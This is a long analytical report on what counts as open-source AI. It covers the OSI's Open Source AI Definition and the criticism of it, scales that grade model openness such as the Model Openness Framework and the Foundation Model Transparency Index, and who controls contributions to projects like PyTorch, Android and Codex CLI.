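In September 2024 a complaint on the OSI's forum pointed out that the Llama 2 group had been able to vote minus one on a component, while the other groups could not. The OSI admitted the oversight, removed the negative votes, recounted and got the same results. This reasonably settles the arithmetic, but nobody knows how those members would have voted on the other groups' form. Critics also told the OSI that voting was the wrong method, that its selection of volunteers was biased and that the results showed no consensus. The OSI replied that the vote was only a signal of priorities, which anyone could then challenge in public. But the exact count mattered less than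 the cutoff, which the OSI's staff had chosen.

The OSI calls its position on training data the most contentious outcome of the process. On 10 and 11 October 2024, it brought 18 experts to a workshop in Paris to recommend how developers should design and license datasets and how governments should regulate them. It published version 1.0 of the definition on 28 October without waiting for the workshop's white paper.

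### Trying it on 13 systems

Volunteers had meanwhile tested drafts of the definition on 13 systems, mostly in May 2024. The OSI hoped that a rule that did not require developers to release datasets would admit Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Llama 2, Grok and Phi-2. The rule did both. The table combines the OSI's results with its list of reviewers.

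| System | Result | Listed reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Passed | Four, three of them from EleutherAI |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Passed | Two, both from Google |
| Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360) | Passed | One, from LLM360 |
| T5 (Google) | Passed | One |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | Would pass with another licence | Two, one from BLOOM's own governance group |
| StarCoder2 (BigCode) | Would pass with another licence | None |
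| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | Would pass with another licence | Two |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Failed | Four, two of them from Meta |
| Grok (xAI) | Failed | Two |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | Failed | One |
| Mixtral (Mistral) | Failed | Three |
| Arctic, OpenCV, Viking | No result | One each |

The OSAID requires more than an open-source licence, which is why Mixtral failed it. Mistral published the model's weights under Apache 2.0, which satisfies the OSI for software, but did not publish the other required components. BLOOM had the required components, but its licence did not meet the definition.

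The exercise is weak evidence that the definition works. Most volunteers never finished their reviews because they could not find the documents they needed. LLM360 certified its own models. The reviewers used drafts of the definition, versions 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, and knew which answers the OSI hoped for on the best-known systems. The OSI describes the results as a learning moment and "not certifications of any kind".

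The OSI concluded that it should keep approving legal terms, as it does for software, but not rule on whether a particular model meets its definition. A developer can claim that its model does, and anyone who doubts the claim must look for the same sort of documents that the volunteers failed to find.

### Whether developers should have to publish their data

Three days after the definition's release, Bradley Kühn criticised it on the blog of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit that supports free-software projects. *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024) argued that the public must be able to reproduce the process that built a system, and that the definition requires too little information about training data to make this possible. Kühn traced the flaw to the OSI's insistence that at least one existing system meet the definition. He argued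 that this gave more influence to companies that stood to gain from the label and encouraged the OSI to accept whatever the first developers had done.

Kühn was less certain about what the rule should be. Kühn's ideal was a model trained only on public, freely licensed data, but Kühn thought an acceptable compromise might exist and could take a decade to find. The original Open Source Definition came after many years of experience with free software. Kühn therefore wanted the OSI to withdraw the OSAID and republish it as "recommendations", and planned to stand for the OSI's board on that single issue. Kühn also asked why painters, novelists and musicians had no part in writing a definition that affects the use of their work.

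The main defence from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) is that the law often lets a developer train on data but not share it. Patients may agree to let researchers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have the records published. European copyright law permits some training on protected works but gives no right to redistribute them. The public domain also differs between countries, and the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of Italy, which claims rights over images of Michelangelo's David. A large dataset will almost certainly contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the OSI thinks a model should not lose its open-source status if such material is discovered. It argues that requiring all data to be open would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche while proprietary developers trained on everything else.

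These are good reasons for a hospital not to publish its records, but weaker reasons for calling the resulting model open source. A programmer who can't release part of a program because someone else owns it has done nothing wrong, but can't call that part open source. The OSI answers that practitioners don't necessarily use the original data to modify a trained model, and that they can train a new one on other data if they have the code and a description of the original data. It adds that the software definition makes exact reproduction possible without requiring it. But a program's published source is enough to attempt a rebuild, while a description of unshareable data is not enough to attempt one for a model.

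Whether someone needs the training data depends largely on what they want to modify. A firm that wants better summaries of its own documents needs only the weights and a description of the data, but a researcher who wants to remove a set of biased records and see what changes needs the records themselves. The OSI acknowledges this when it calls open data the best way for users to study a system.

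The OSI's argument that requiring open training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche is also weaker than it was in 2024. In its 2025 report, the OSI welcomed Common Pile, a large open dataset from EleutherAI, and models from the OLMo project trained entirely on open datasets. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. Fully open models now exist, but not in medicine or other fields that depend on private records, where the OSI's case remains strongest.

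Bruce Perens, who co-founded the OSI and wrote the Open Source Definition, takes the objection about data further. He told FOSS Force, a free-software news site, that if an AI system remembers conversations, its users become open-source contributors, and that many would rather keep their conversations private. This is a poor objection to the OSAID, because people write private letters in open-source word processors without having to publish them, and a stored conversation becomes training data only if somebody trains on it.

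### The Free Software Foundation and Debian

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded, goes further than Kühn. FOSS Force quotes the foundation's position that a machine-learning application can't be called free unless all its training data is free too. In February 2025, FSF staff spoke at FOSDEM, a yearly conference of free-software developers in Brussels. Their talk, *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications*, announced that the foundation was preparing formal criteria. In slides hosted by FOSDEM, they warned against lowering standards and wanted users to be able to retrain a system from scratch, as well as continue its training.

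The FSF does not seem to have published finished criteria, but its position has not changed. In April 2026 its licensing manager called RAIL licences unethical and nonfree. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the FSF objected partly because these licences do not require the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code, which it says users really need. The FSF and the OSI therefore both reject restrictions on use, but disagree about whether a description of the training data can replace the data itself.

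Debian's opinion carries some weight because the OSI took much of the original Open Source Definition from Debian's Free Software Guidelines. Debian is a volunteer project that assembles a widely used version of Linux, and its "main" section holds only software that meets the guidelines. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had sat in the OSI's Llama 2 group, proposed excluding from main any model released without its training data or training program (*Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, 2025). According to an appendix Debian published with the proposal, some of the excluded models might satisfy the OSAID.

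Eight members seconded the proposal, but others asked how many such models Debian's main archive already contained. In Debian's *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), Russ Allbery argued that a model trained on non-free data is "definitionally non-free". Clint Adams replied that main appeared to contain plenty of them, in breach of Debian's existing rule. Zhou then withdrew the proposal (Debian, *General Resolution*, 2025).

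The question was still open in February 2026, when a member resubmitted a counter-proposal in Debian's thread *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). In August, Debian's members voted on a separate matter from Zhou's proposal, the use of language models in Debian (*General Resolution*, 2026). The episode gives the OSI some support. Many Debian developers believe in the strict rule, but they have not yet agreed to apply it, which could mean removing software that people already use.

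### Whether AI needs a definition of its own

Amanda Brock, head of the British organisation OpenUK and a former OSI board member, thinks the OSI should never have defined open-source AI. Brock told FOSS Force that the original definition still works and that adding another has undermined it. As evidence, Brock cited a Meta-sponsored report with invented definitions of both open-source AI and open-source software. Brock thinks software, data and weights raise different legal questions, so each should have its own terms, perhaps including a new "Open Model Definition". OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" where it can.

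The OSI replies that the old definition concerns programs and did not settle what a model's source is. Governments also needed an answer. Jordan Maris, the OSI's EU policy analyst, notes that the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open-source AI and that its drafters struggled to say which systems should qualify. The EU has since put its own description in the law.

Brock has a point about precision, since "weights under Apache 2.0, no training data" gives a user more information than a yes or no under the OSAID. But the claim that the OSI caused the confusion is hard to accept, because Meta was calling Llama 2 open source in 2023, more than a year before the OSAID existed. A law that grants an exemption also has to define what qualifies, even if engineers prefer a list of parts.

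Companies that publish weights could make the opposite complaint, that the definition asks too much, but they have mostly ignored it. Perens says that most AI vendors have not accepted the OSI as an authority, and calls Meta the most glaring example. When the definition came out, ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quoted Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, as saying that the data requirement went further than many proprietary or supposedly open-source models did. That was still true in August 2026, when Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the OSI asks for.

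Commercial developers have understandable reasons not to disclose their training data in full. A detailed list of sources helps competitors and gives copyright owners something to sue over, as the challenge to Pythia's dataset suggests. The OSI says developers are free to publish less but should not call the result open source. Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, said in 2025 that openness might be a spectrum but open source is a threshold. Linux and the BSD operating systems have very different licences, and both meet that threshold.

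The OSI has become more supportive of open weights since then. In its September 2026 post, it agreed with the many businesses that say open weights widen access to advanced AI and keep the market competitive. But it still wants developers to go further. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that when a developer withholds the data and code, its decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, so a few developers make those decisions for many users.

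According to the same post, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had OSI-approved licences, but a model with such a licence does not necessarily meet the OSAID. The two standards are easy to confuse. Mozilla endorsed the OSAID, but beside its comparison of the sixteen releases it printed the ten criteria of the software definition, which do not mention training data.

### Plans for a revision

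The OSI intended from the start to revise the definition, and in 2024 it asked a committee to suggest changes every quarter. In Amsterdam in 2025, Maffulli and Maris reported on the first ten months. They were encouraged that the developers of DeepSeek R1 and IBM's Granite models had released more training code and infrastructure, but complained that many people still said "open source AI" when they meant open weights. Perens thought this damning, since the definition was meant to reduce "openwashing", the practice of calling something open source when it is not. But as Kühn noted, the OSI has no trademark on "open source AI", so it has no legal power over how companies use the term, and continued misuse is weak evidence about the quality of the definition.

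In 2026 the OSI, under a new executive director, Duane O'Brien, decided it needed a programme broader than the definition. It set up a two-year fellowship with Duke University and chose Gabriel Toscano as the first fellow. Toscano's work includes workshops on the OSAID's effects and on "potential updates or revisions", according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*. The launch sponsors were Red Hat, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Automattic and Mozilla. Google has an interest in the outcome because it publishes the Gemma models.

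*Open Source AI Salons* (2026), from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), describes small discussions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The first took place in Raleigh on 21 October 2026, and the OSI scheduled another for Barcelona six days later. In November the OSI presented the Raleigh meeting as the start of a series on the future of the Open Source AI Definition. Version 1.0 of the definition remains current, and no draft or date for a successor is public.

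The format differs markedly from 2024, when members voted under their own initials. The OSI later concluded that taking feedback only in public had shut out some participants, including companies whose staff had no time to get an official position approved. Private meetings should help those companies, but they offer less to critics who thought the OSI had picked the wrong people the first time, because outsiders will find it harder to see who argued for a change.

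Kühn predicted that any serious change to the definition would be difficult, because once organisations rely on it, the OSI can hardly tell developers that their systems are no longer open source. A requirement to publish training data would disqualify any model that had qualified by only describing its data. A clearer rule for data that developers can already share would cause much less trouble, and would make the definition consistent with the OSI's own explanation of it.

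### Who runs the project

Whatever the OSI decides about data, version 1.0 lets a developer run its project alone. The preamble mentions "collaborative improvement" among the benefits of open source, but the requirements concern users' freedoms, the components and their legal terms. They don't oblige a developer to accept outside changes, explain how it makes decisions or give anyone else a say in them. A company could publish its data, code and weights, refuse every pull request, and still meet the definition.

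The OSI relies instead on forks. It describes open source as giving anyone the ability to "meaningfully fork" a system without further permission, so it insists on the training code and data information. This ability is a real check on the developer of a small model, but forking a large model from the data requires a new training run, and few outsiders can afford the computing power.

The validation results show that giving people rights to a model is different from giving them control over how it is made. T5 passed, although a single company made it and decided what went into it. BLOOM was made by a large collaboration but did not pass because of its licence.

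## Scales that grade how open a model is

Mixtral and Llama 2 both fail the Open Source AI Definition, although only Mixtral has an open licence. Someone choosing between the two needs to know how they differ, so several groups grade each part of a release instead of passing or failing the whole.

In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that even a single scale from closed to open is too simple for AI. One developer may publish weights but keep the training data secret, while another documents a model thoroughly but limits how people may deploy it. It is hard to say which is more open. The paper proposes a matrix that rates data, model files, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure separately. Even one component may need more than one grade. In *Assessing data transparency*, Blankvoort (2026) points out that developers often publish their fine-tuning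 data but not the huge collection of web pages they first trained the model on.

### The Model Openness Framework

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the Linux Foundation's scale. It separates completeness, meaning which parts a developer releases, from openness, meaning whether each part has an open licence. The framework has 17 components in three classes, and each class includes everything in the one below it.

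| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| **III, Open Model** | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, and summary sheets for the model and its data (sample outputs are optional) |
| **II, Open Tooling** | All of Class III, plus training, inference and evaluation code, evaluation data, and supporting libraries and tools |
| **I, Open Science** | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and checkpoints from intermediate stages (other metadata is optional) |

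The Model Openness Framework requires an OSI-approved licence for code. For weights, White and colleagues prefer an open-data licence written by the Linux Foundation, but they also accept OSI-approved ones. A developer who adds use restrictions to the licence gets no class, however much they publish. Licensing is therefore pass-or-fail, and the framework's grades measure only how complete a release is.

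Training datasets are an exception, because a developer must supply them for Class I but can do so under any licence or none. Elsewhere in the same paper, White and colleagues write that the data must have an open licence, so the rule is unclear. On the looser reading, outsiders could download and inspect a Class I model's training data without permission to reuse it.

Developers classify their own models, and can do so with the Model Openness Tool, a web form from LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, which also gives them a badge to display. Self-classification takes few resources and avoids the problem that stopped the OSI's volunteers, who could not find other people's documents. Outsiders can file a dispute, but no central authority checks the claims, so a badge is reliable only if someone chooses to check it.

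### The European Open Source AI Index

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index. They do the grading themselves and link to the evidence. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), began in July 2023 with a table of chatbots called Opening Up ChatGPT. They worried about "open-washing", particularly by companies that put an open licence on one part of a system and might then claim the European Union's exemptions for open-source AI.

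For each criterion, the researchers mark a system open, partial or closed. In the table that preceded the European Open Source AI Index, an open mark counted as one point and a partial mark as half, and an early OLMo model scored 12.5 out of 14. The index now has 12 criteria. Five cover the availability of training data, weights and training code, with separate marks for the base model and the fine-tuned version that people use. Six cover documentation, and one covers licences.

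The two dropped criteria covered whether people could install the model as a ready-made package or call it over the internet. Dropping them was sensible. In September 2025, for example, the European Open Source AI Index noted that the fully open Swiss model Apertus was not yet on Ollama, a program for running models at home, but this hardly matters to anyone studying the model.

Because the licence is one of 12 criteria, a ban on certain uses lowers a developer's score by one point at most. BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, comes third in the European Open Source AI Index's list of August 2026, which appears to run from most to least open. White and colleagues would give BLOOM no class because of its licence. Both results are defensible, because a researcher studying how BLOOM learned is hardly affected by the licence's ban on giving medical advice, but a company that wants to sell medical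 advice cannot use the model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they disclose, whether or not they let anyone download a model. Its 100 indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The 34 indicators on resources include the computing hardware a company used and its five largest sources for each way it acquires data.

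For the latest edition, from December 2025, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, which averaged 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

Developers of open models scored higher than the rest on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, whereas DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, well below the average for all 13 companies. Writer, which Wan and colleagues do not count as an open developer, ranked in the top three. Whether a company publishes weights is therefore a poor guide to how much else it discloses.

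The scales can also give one developer very different grades. IBM's Granite ranks about seventieth of some 120 systems on the European list, below DeepSeek R1. The grades probably differ because IBM describes its training data in detail, which earns points from Wan and colleagues, but releases less of the data itself, and the European researchers want it released. The two grades also cover different versions of Granite.

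### Grading Olmo and Kimi

Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which the Allen Institute for AI released in December 2025, is one of the most open current models. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a month later, is close to weights-only. The table applies the criteria published in the European Open Source AI Index's *Main database of generative AI systems* to the researchers' notes on the two models, in the index's *OLMo* and *Kimi K2.5*. The marks are an interpretation of those notes, and a blank entry counts as closed.

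| Criterion | Olmo 3.1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model data | Open | Closed |
| Fine-tuning data | Open | Closed |
| Base model weights | Open | Closed |
| Final weights | Open | Open |
| Training code | Open | Closed |
| Code documentation | Open | Closed |
| Hardware and training set-up | Open | Open |
| Preprint | Open | Partial or open |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Partial or open | Closed |
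| Model summary sheet | Open | Partial or open |
| Data summary sheet | Open | Closed |
| Licence | Partial or open | Closed or partial |
| **Points out of 12** | **11 to 12** | **3 to 4.5** |

Olmo can lose points only on small matters. It is unclear whether its peer-reviewed paper covers the whole system. Its weights are under Apache 2.0, but a full mark for licensing also requires OSI-approved licences on the data. Kimi loses most of its points on data and code. Moonshot's Kimi code repository contains no code, and it published only the fine-tuned weights, so outsiders cannot start from the base model and tune it differently. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* describes a similar case, another Chinese model from early 2026 with published weights but no data sources that the researchers could find.

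Olmo appears to have the parts required for Class I of the Model Openness Framework, including the datasets and training code, but each part would also need a suitable licence. If only the data summary sheet lacked an open licence, for example, Olmo would not qualify for any of the three classes.

Kimi gets no class because its licence is a modified version of the MIT licence that the OSI has not approved. Even under the ordinary MIT licence, Kimi would reach Class III only if Moonshot also released code for the architecture and a summary sheet for the data. Smith and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 reached Class III in January 2025 without releasing its training data.

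A newer scale comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its *Openness Index Methodology* gives each component up to three points and converts the total, out of 18, to a score out of 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave OLMo 89, the highest score at the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 67. The firm's draft scoring rules, *Openness Index V1.0*, give a model with secret weights two of the three points for availability if customers can call it over the internet and see all of its output. This is a generous use of "open", since the owner can cut those customers off at any time.

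### What developers disclose now

Mozilla's comparison of open releases showed that many strong models now come with weights, but few come with a full account of their training data. In a capability ranking for 1 September 2026 that Mozilla reproduced, the top four models were closed and the next four had open weights. The first four systems in the European list are YuLan, Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo, all made by universities, non-profits or research collaborations. The best-known commercial releases, such as OpenAI's GPT OSS, DeepSeek's models, Kimi and Llama 4, come much further down.

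The Transparency Index is the longest record of how disclosure has changed. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. In December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *News overview* described Mistral's next release, Mistral 3, as "Lightweight on Openness".

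Large developers have probably become more secretive, but by less than the 17-point fall in the average score suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. In 2024, companies had also earned many points by giving the researchers previously unpublished information. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the most transparent companies.

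### Openwashing and the choice of criterion

The European researchers' index includes any generative system that its developer markets as open, so it shows how far each release falls short of that claim. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss privacy company Proton, ranked last in August 2026. Proton advertised Lumo's code as "fully open source" and said the chatbot relied on open-source models. Dingemanse (2025) objected that readers had to guess which models, and called Lumo the least open "open" assistant in the index. The index can't measure a company's intentions, and it sets no score below which a claim counts as openwashing.

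Grades may help companies openwash. Smith and colleagues report that some scholars worry selective disclosure improves a company's reputation without making it more accountable. A company with a poor overall result can advertise the one criterion it meets or the one scale that favours it. The lowest class of the Model Openness Framework is called "Open Model", so a developer can earn a badge with that name while keeping its data secret.

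White and colleagues guard against some of this by using classes instead of a calculated total, so a developer cannot make up for a missing component with extra work on another. The European index allows such trade-offs to some extent, because a peer-reviewed paper counts for as much as all of the base model's training data. Equal weighting does not match what users care about. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) describe a survey in which music-AI researchers considered open code, model weights and documentation more essential than some other criteria. The best protection is to publish the score for each criterion beside the total, as the European researchers do, so that readers can look up the part they need.

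### No marks for how a project is run

None of the 17 components in the Model Openness Framework concerns outside contributions, decision-making or maintenance. White and colleagues praise open communities with "neutral governance" in their background section, but a developer gets no credit for having such a community. The closest provision for outside involvement is the developer's email address, which goes in a configuration file. The framework also leaves safety and security out of scope.

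The European criteria, both the current 12 and the earlier 14, have the same gap. The researchers check whether code exists and whether its authors explained it, but not whether anyone accepts corrections to it. The earlier set gave credit for a versioned package release, which shows that somebody prepared one version properly but not that they will fix it later.

Wan and colleagues come closer. One of their indicators covers bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report faults, and the 2023 and 2024 editions also covered how a company decides on releases. But companies earn these points by disclosing their practices, whatever those practices are. A company whose chief executive makes every decision alone could earn the point by saying so, and a company could also earn a point by publishing a policy of abandoning each model after six months.

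A public-source release can therefore get the highest grade, just as it can meet the OSI's definition. It could qualify for Class I even if the company that released it stopped work on it soon afterward. Olmo's grades would be the same whether or not the Allen Institute accepted outside code, and BLOOM's are no higher because a large collaboration built it.

Scales meant to describe what a developer released can reasonably leave out who controls the project, but the omission becomes a problem when funders use them to decide which projects deserve support. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) treats the licence as one layer of open source, alongside the team, collaborative development and governance. Yet it recommends that the European Union fund projects that meet the OSI's definition, and that it use the Model Openness Framework and a standard for digital public goods to reward deeper openness.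 Under the framework, some of that reward would go to companies that share no control with anyone.

In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) also recommend the framework for judging openness but deal with governance separately. They want developers and others involved to set out who is responsible for what and to give people a way to seek redress. They would also tie renewed funding to regular reports on results.

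Grading governance separately is better than adding governance points to an existing total, because a company could use those points to make up for keeping its data secret. Governance can also change while the published files stay the same, so a governance grade would need a date and regular rechecking. For example, OpenAI stopped accepting outside code for Codex CLI without changing its licence.

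## Who may change the code: contribution rules and project control

Control over the official version of a program consists of several separate powers. A company can keep all of them, as OpenAI does with Codex CLI, or give some away. They are easiest to see by following a single change to the code.

### From pull request to release

Suppose that in 2021, when PyTorch still belongs to Meta, a programmer at a chip company finds that it gives wrong results on the company's chips. The programmer copies the code, corrects it and opens a pull request on GitHub.

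Before accepting code, Meta asks contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement. Under a typical agreement, contributors keep the copyright in their work but give the company a broad licence to it, often including the right to publish it under other terms. Stricter agreements transfer the copyright itself. The Linux kernel's developers ask only for a signed line certifying that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

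Companies want these agreements partly to protect themselves if someone, such as a contributor's employer, later claims to own the code. Under a copyleft licence, the agreements can also make the company the only one able to sell a closed version, but PyTorch's permissive licence lets anyone sell one.

Hugging Face required no such agreement for Transformers, its library for downloading and fine-tuning models, but it still moved a related program from Apache 2.0 to a restrictive licence. One company then joined a fork of that program and stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects, according to a programmer at the company interviewed for *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024).

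Automated tests usually run before a maintainer reviews the change, which can save maintainers a lot of work. A pull request to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, must pass about 200 tests before anyone needs to look at it. A maintainer then reads the change, checks that it does what it should, and decides whether the project should maintain it for years.

A correct change can fail at this point because it doesn't fit the roadmap, the owner's plan for future versions, which outsiders often can't see. A programmer who worked on TensorFlow, Google's rival to PyTorch, told Osborne and colleagues that Google discussed proposals internally and that the overall roadmap was "not visible to outsiders". An engineer who worked on PyTorch for a hardware company described regular private meetings where that company and Meta exchanged release plans. The engineer's team also lobbied Meta to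 keep AMD's problems from slowing its own work. The programmer in this example might get into such a meeting, but a volunteer with an equally good fix would not.

Once a reviewer approves a change, someone with commit rights has to merge it into the official code. Under PyTorch's rules at the time, merging involved Facebook's own systems and could "only be triggered by Facebook employees". Yue and Nagle (2025) write in *Igniting Innovation* that Meta ran its products on the newest PyTorch code, so the public repository was in effect a copy of one inside the company.

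The fix reaches most users when someone builds a new version and uploads it from the project's account. Whoever holds the passwords and signing keys decides when that happens, and could in principle publish a version that differs from the public code. If Meta refuses the fix, the programmer can still publish a corrected version. But Meta owns the trademark, so the programmer can't call it PyTorch, and most people will install the version whose name they know.

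Osborne and colleagues compared PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers up to September 2022. In each case, the company that owned the project employed the maintainers, held the trademark and set the contribution rules. Meta's staff made 84% of the commits (recorded sets of changes) to PyTorch, Google's made 85% for TensorFlow, and Hugging Face's made 91% for Transformers. Outsiders' experiences still differed between projects. They praised the discussion around PyTorch and Transformers but found TensorFlow's maintainers more transactional. This contrast is based on ten interviews from 350 invitations, so it is much less certain than the commit counts.

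### Android's move behind closed doors

Google holds all of these powers over Android. Until 2025, it developed most of the system privately but worked on some parts in public, including the Bluetooth software and the update system. In March 2025, Google confirmed that it would move all development to its internal branches, or working copies of the code, as Android Authority reported in *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025). Google would publish the source code for a change only when it released a version containing that change.

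Google explained that its public Android branch often lagged behind the internal one and that merging the two introduced errors, according to TechSpot. Google told Android Authority that outsiders can still submit patches through the public review site. Google still decides which patches to accept. It has since cut source releases to two a year, but the schedule for security patches did not change, according to LWN's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year*.

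OSnews concluded that software is technically open source even if its owner develops it in secret and occasionally publishes the result. But an outsider may now spend weeks on a patch for code that is months old, only to learn that Google has already rewritten that part. Outsiders also cannot object to a design while there is still time to change it. The move to secret development most affects developers without ties to Google's phone-making partners.

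### PyTorch before and after the foundation

Meta, by contrast, transferred PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Nvidia, AMD and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Meta on the governing board.

Meta said at the time of the transfer that the project's separate technical governance would stay the same. The foundation is a fund that raises and spends money to support the code, and the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement* treats the code project as a separate entity. Under PyTorch's own rules, maintainers each look after one module, core maintainers oversee them, and a lead core maintainer makes the final decision. PyTorch (2026) lists Alban Desmaison in that role.

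Under the same rules, anyone who contributes enough and becomes a maintainer gets write access. But Yue and Nagle observed that in July 2024, almost two years after the transfer, only Meta's employees could complete a merge. Both may have been true, since a maintainer can have the authority to approve a change but still need a Meta employee to merge it.

Yue and Nagle studied whether outside companies contribute more to a project when its owner gives up control. They distinguish access rights (what a firm may do with the technology now) from control rights (who decides its future). The two usually change together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. PyTorch is an unusually good test of the effect of control rights because its licence stayed the same when its governance changed.

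The theory concerns what economists call hold-up. A chip maker may spend months connecting its hardware to PyTorch, and that investment is worth little if Meta later drops support for it. A firm that only builds applications with PyTorch faces less risk because it uses the same interface as everybody else. Chip makers should therefore respond the most when Meta can no longer decide alone.

Yue and Nagle tested this using records of 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. Participation by outside firms rose by about 25% after the transfer and stayed higher. Chip makers accounted for the lasting increase, while application developers and cloud companies contributed about as much as before. Meta's activity rose at first and then fell sharply, so the total number of contributors grew only slightly.

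Over PyTorch's whole history, Meta made about 71% of the commits and outside companies about 18%. If outside companies' commits had risen in line with their participation, total commits would have grown by 4% to 5%, and a drop of about 6% in Meta's commits would have cancelled that gain. Yue and Nagle attribute this to incentives, since a company that no longer controls a project has less reason to pay for it.

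The pattern Yue and Nagle found fits the theory well, but another explanation is possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the transfer, and demand for AI chips soared. That gave chip makers a strong reason to improve their PyTorch support no matter who ran the project. Yue and Nagle also compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, whose governance did not change. This comparison only partly rules out the other explanation, because researchers already preferred PyTorch, so the new money probably went there. Nagle's research group takes funding from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, although neither had a role in the analysis.

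Chip makers still seem to value a seat on the bodies that govern a project. In September 2026 the Chinese chip maker Cambricon and Alibaba's cloud business joined the PyTorch Foundation as Platinum members. According to Futurum's *PyTorch Foundation Deepens Chinese AI Ecosystem Ties*, each received one seat on the governing board and one on the technical advisory council.

### Who votes in the Agentic AI Foundation

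The Agentic AI Foundation took over goose from Block. Anthropic also gave it the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI gave it AGENTS.md, a file format for instructions to coding agents. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the foundation as a "directed fund" of the Linux Foundation, the same arrangement as PyTorch's.

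The Agentic AI Foundation started with eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the foundation, each has one seat on the technical committee, so the three companies that donated projects can't outvote the other five. The dozens of companies in the lower Gold and Silver tiers have no seats of their own on this committee. The foundation announced that David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs the governing board.

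The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals to join. These tasks are separate from deciding what goes into MCP. The foundation planned separate rules for each project's structure, contributions and process for making changes. In the foundation's first months, its members were still discussing which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the board.

Yue and Nagle's reasoning about chip makers also applies to MCP. Google and Microsoft would take a risk if they built products on a standard that Anthropic, a competitor, could change alone, and giving each company a seat reduces that risk. Independent developers get much less from the arrangement, and their influence depends on the rules of the individual project, such as goose's rule on prior agreement.

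### Codex and the limits of 2026

OpenAI once accepted outside code for Codex, with strict checks on where the code came from and who was legally responsible for it. Codex was still open to invited contributors in late August 2026, according to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026), so the complete ban is recent. On its open-source page, OpenAI still tells readers they can "contribute improvements" on GitHub.

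The same page says that OpenAI develops key parts of Codex "in the open", which is fair, since people can follow the work on GitHub as it happens, although they can't send in code. By contrast, outsiders can send Google a patch for Android but can't watch the development.

| | Can outsiders watch the work? | Can they submit code? | Who accepts a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Android** | No, only the published result | Yes | Google |
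| **PyTorch** | Yes, apart from private meetings | Yes | Maintainers, under one lead |
| **goose** | Yes | Yes, after public agreement | Its maintainers |
| **Codex CLI** | Yes | No | OpenAI |

Many other projects restricted contributions in 2026, mostly because AI had made code easy to write but not to review. In a February post, GitHub compared the resulting influx of contributions to the "Eternal September" of the 1990s, when a constant stream of newcomers overwhelmed the early internet's discussion groups. Open-source contributors once had to join a mailing list, learn its customs and format a patch correctly. GitHub admits this shut people out, but it also filtered for people who cared about the project.

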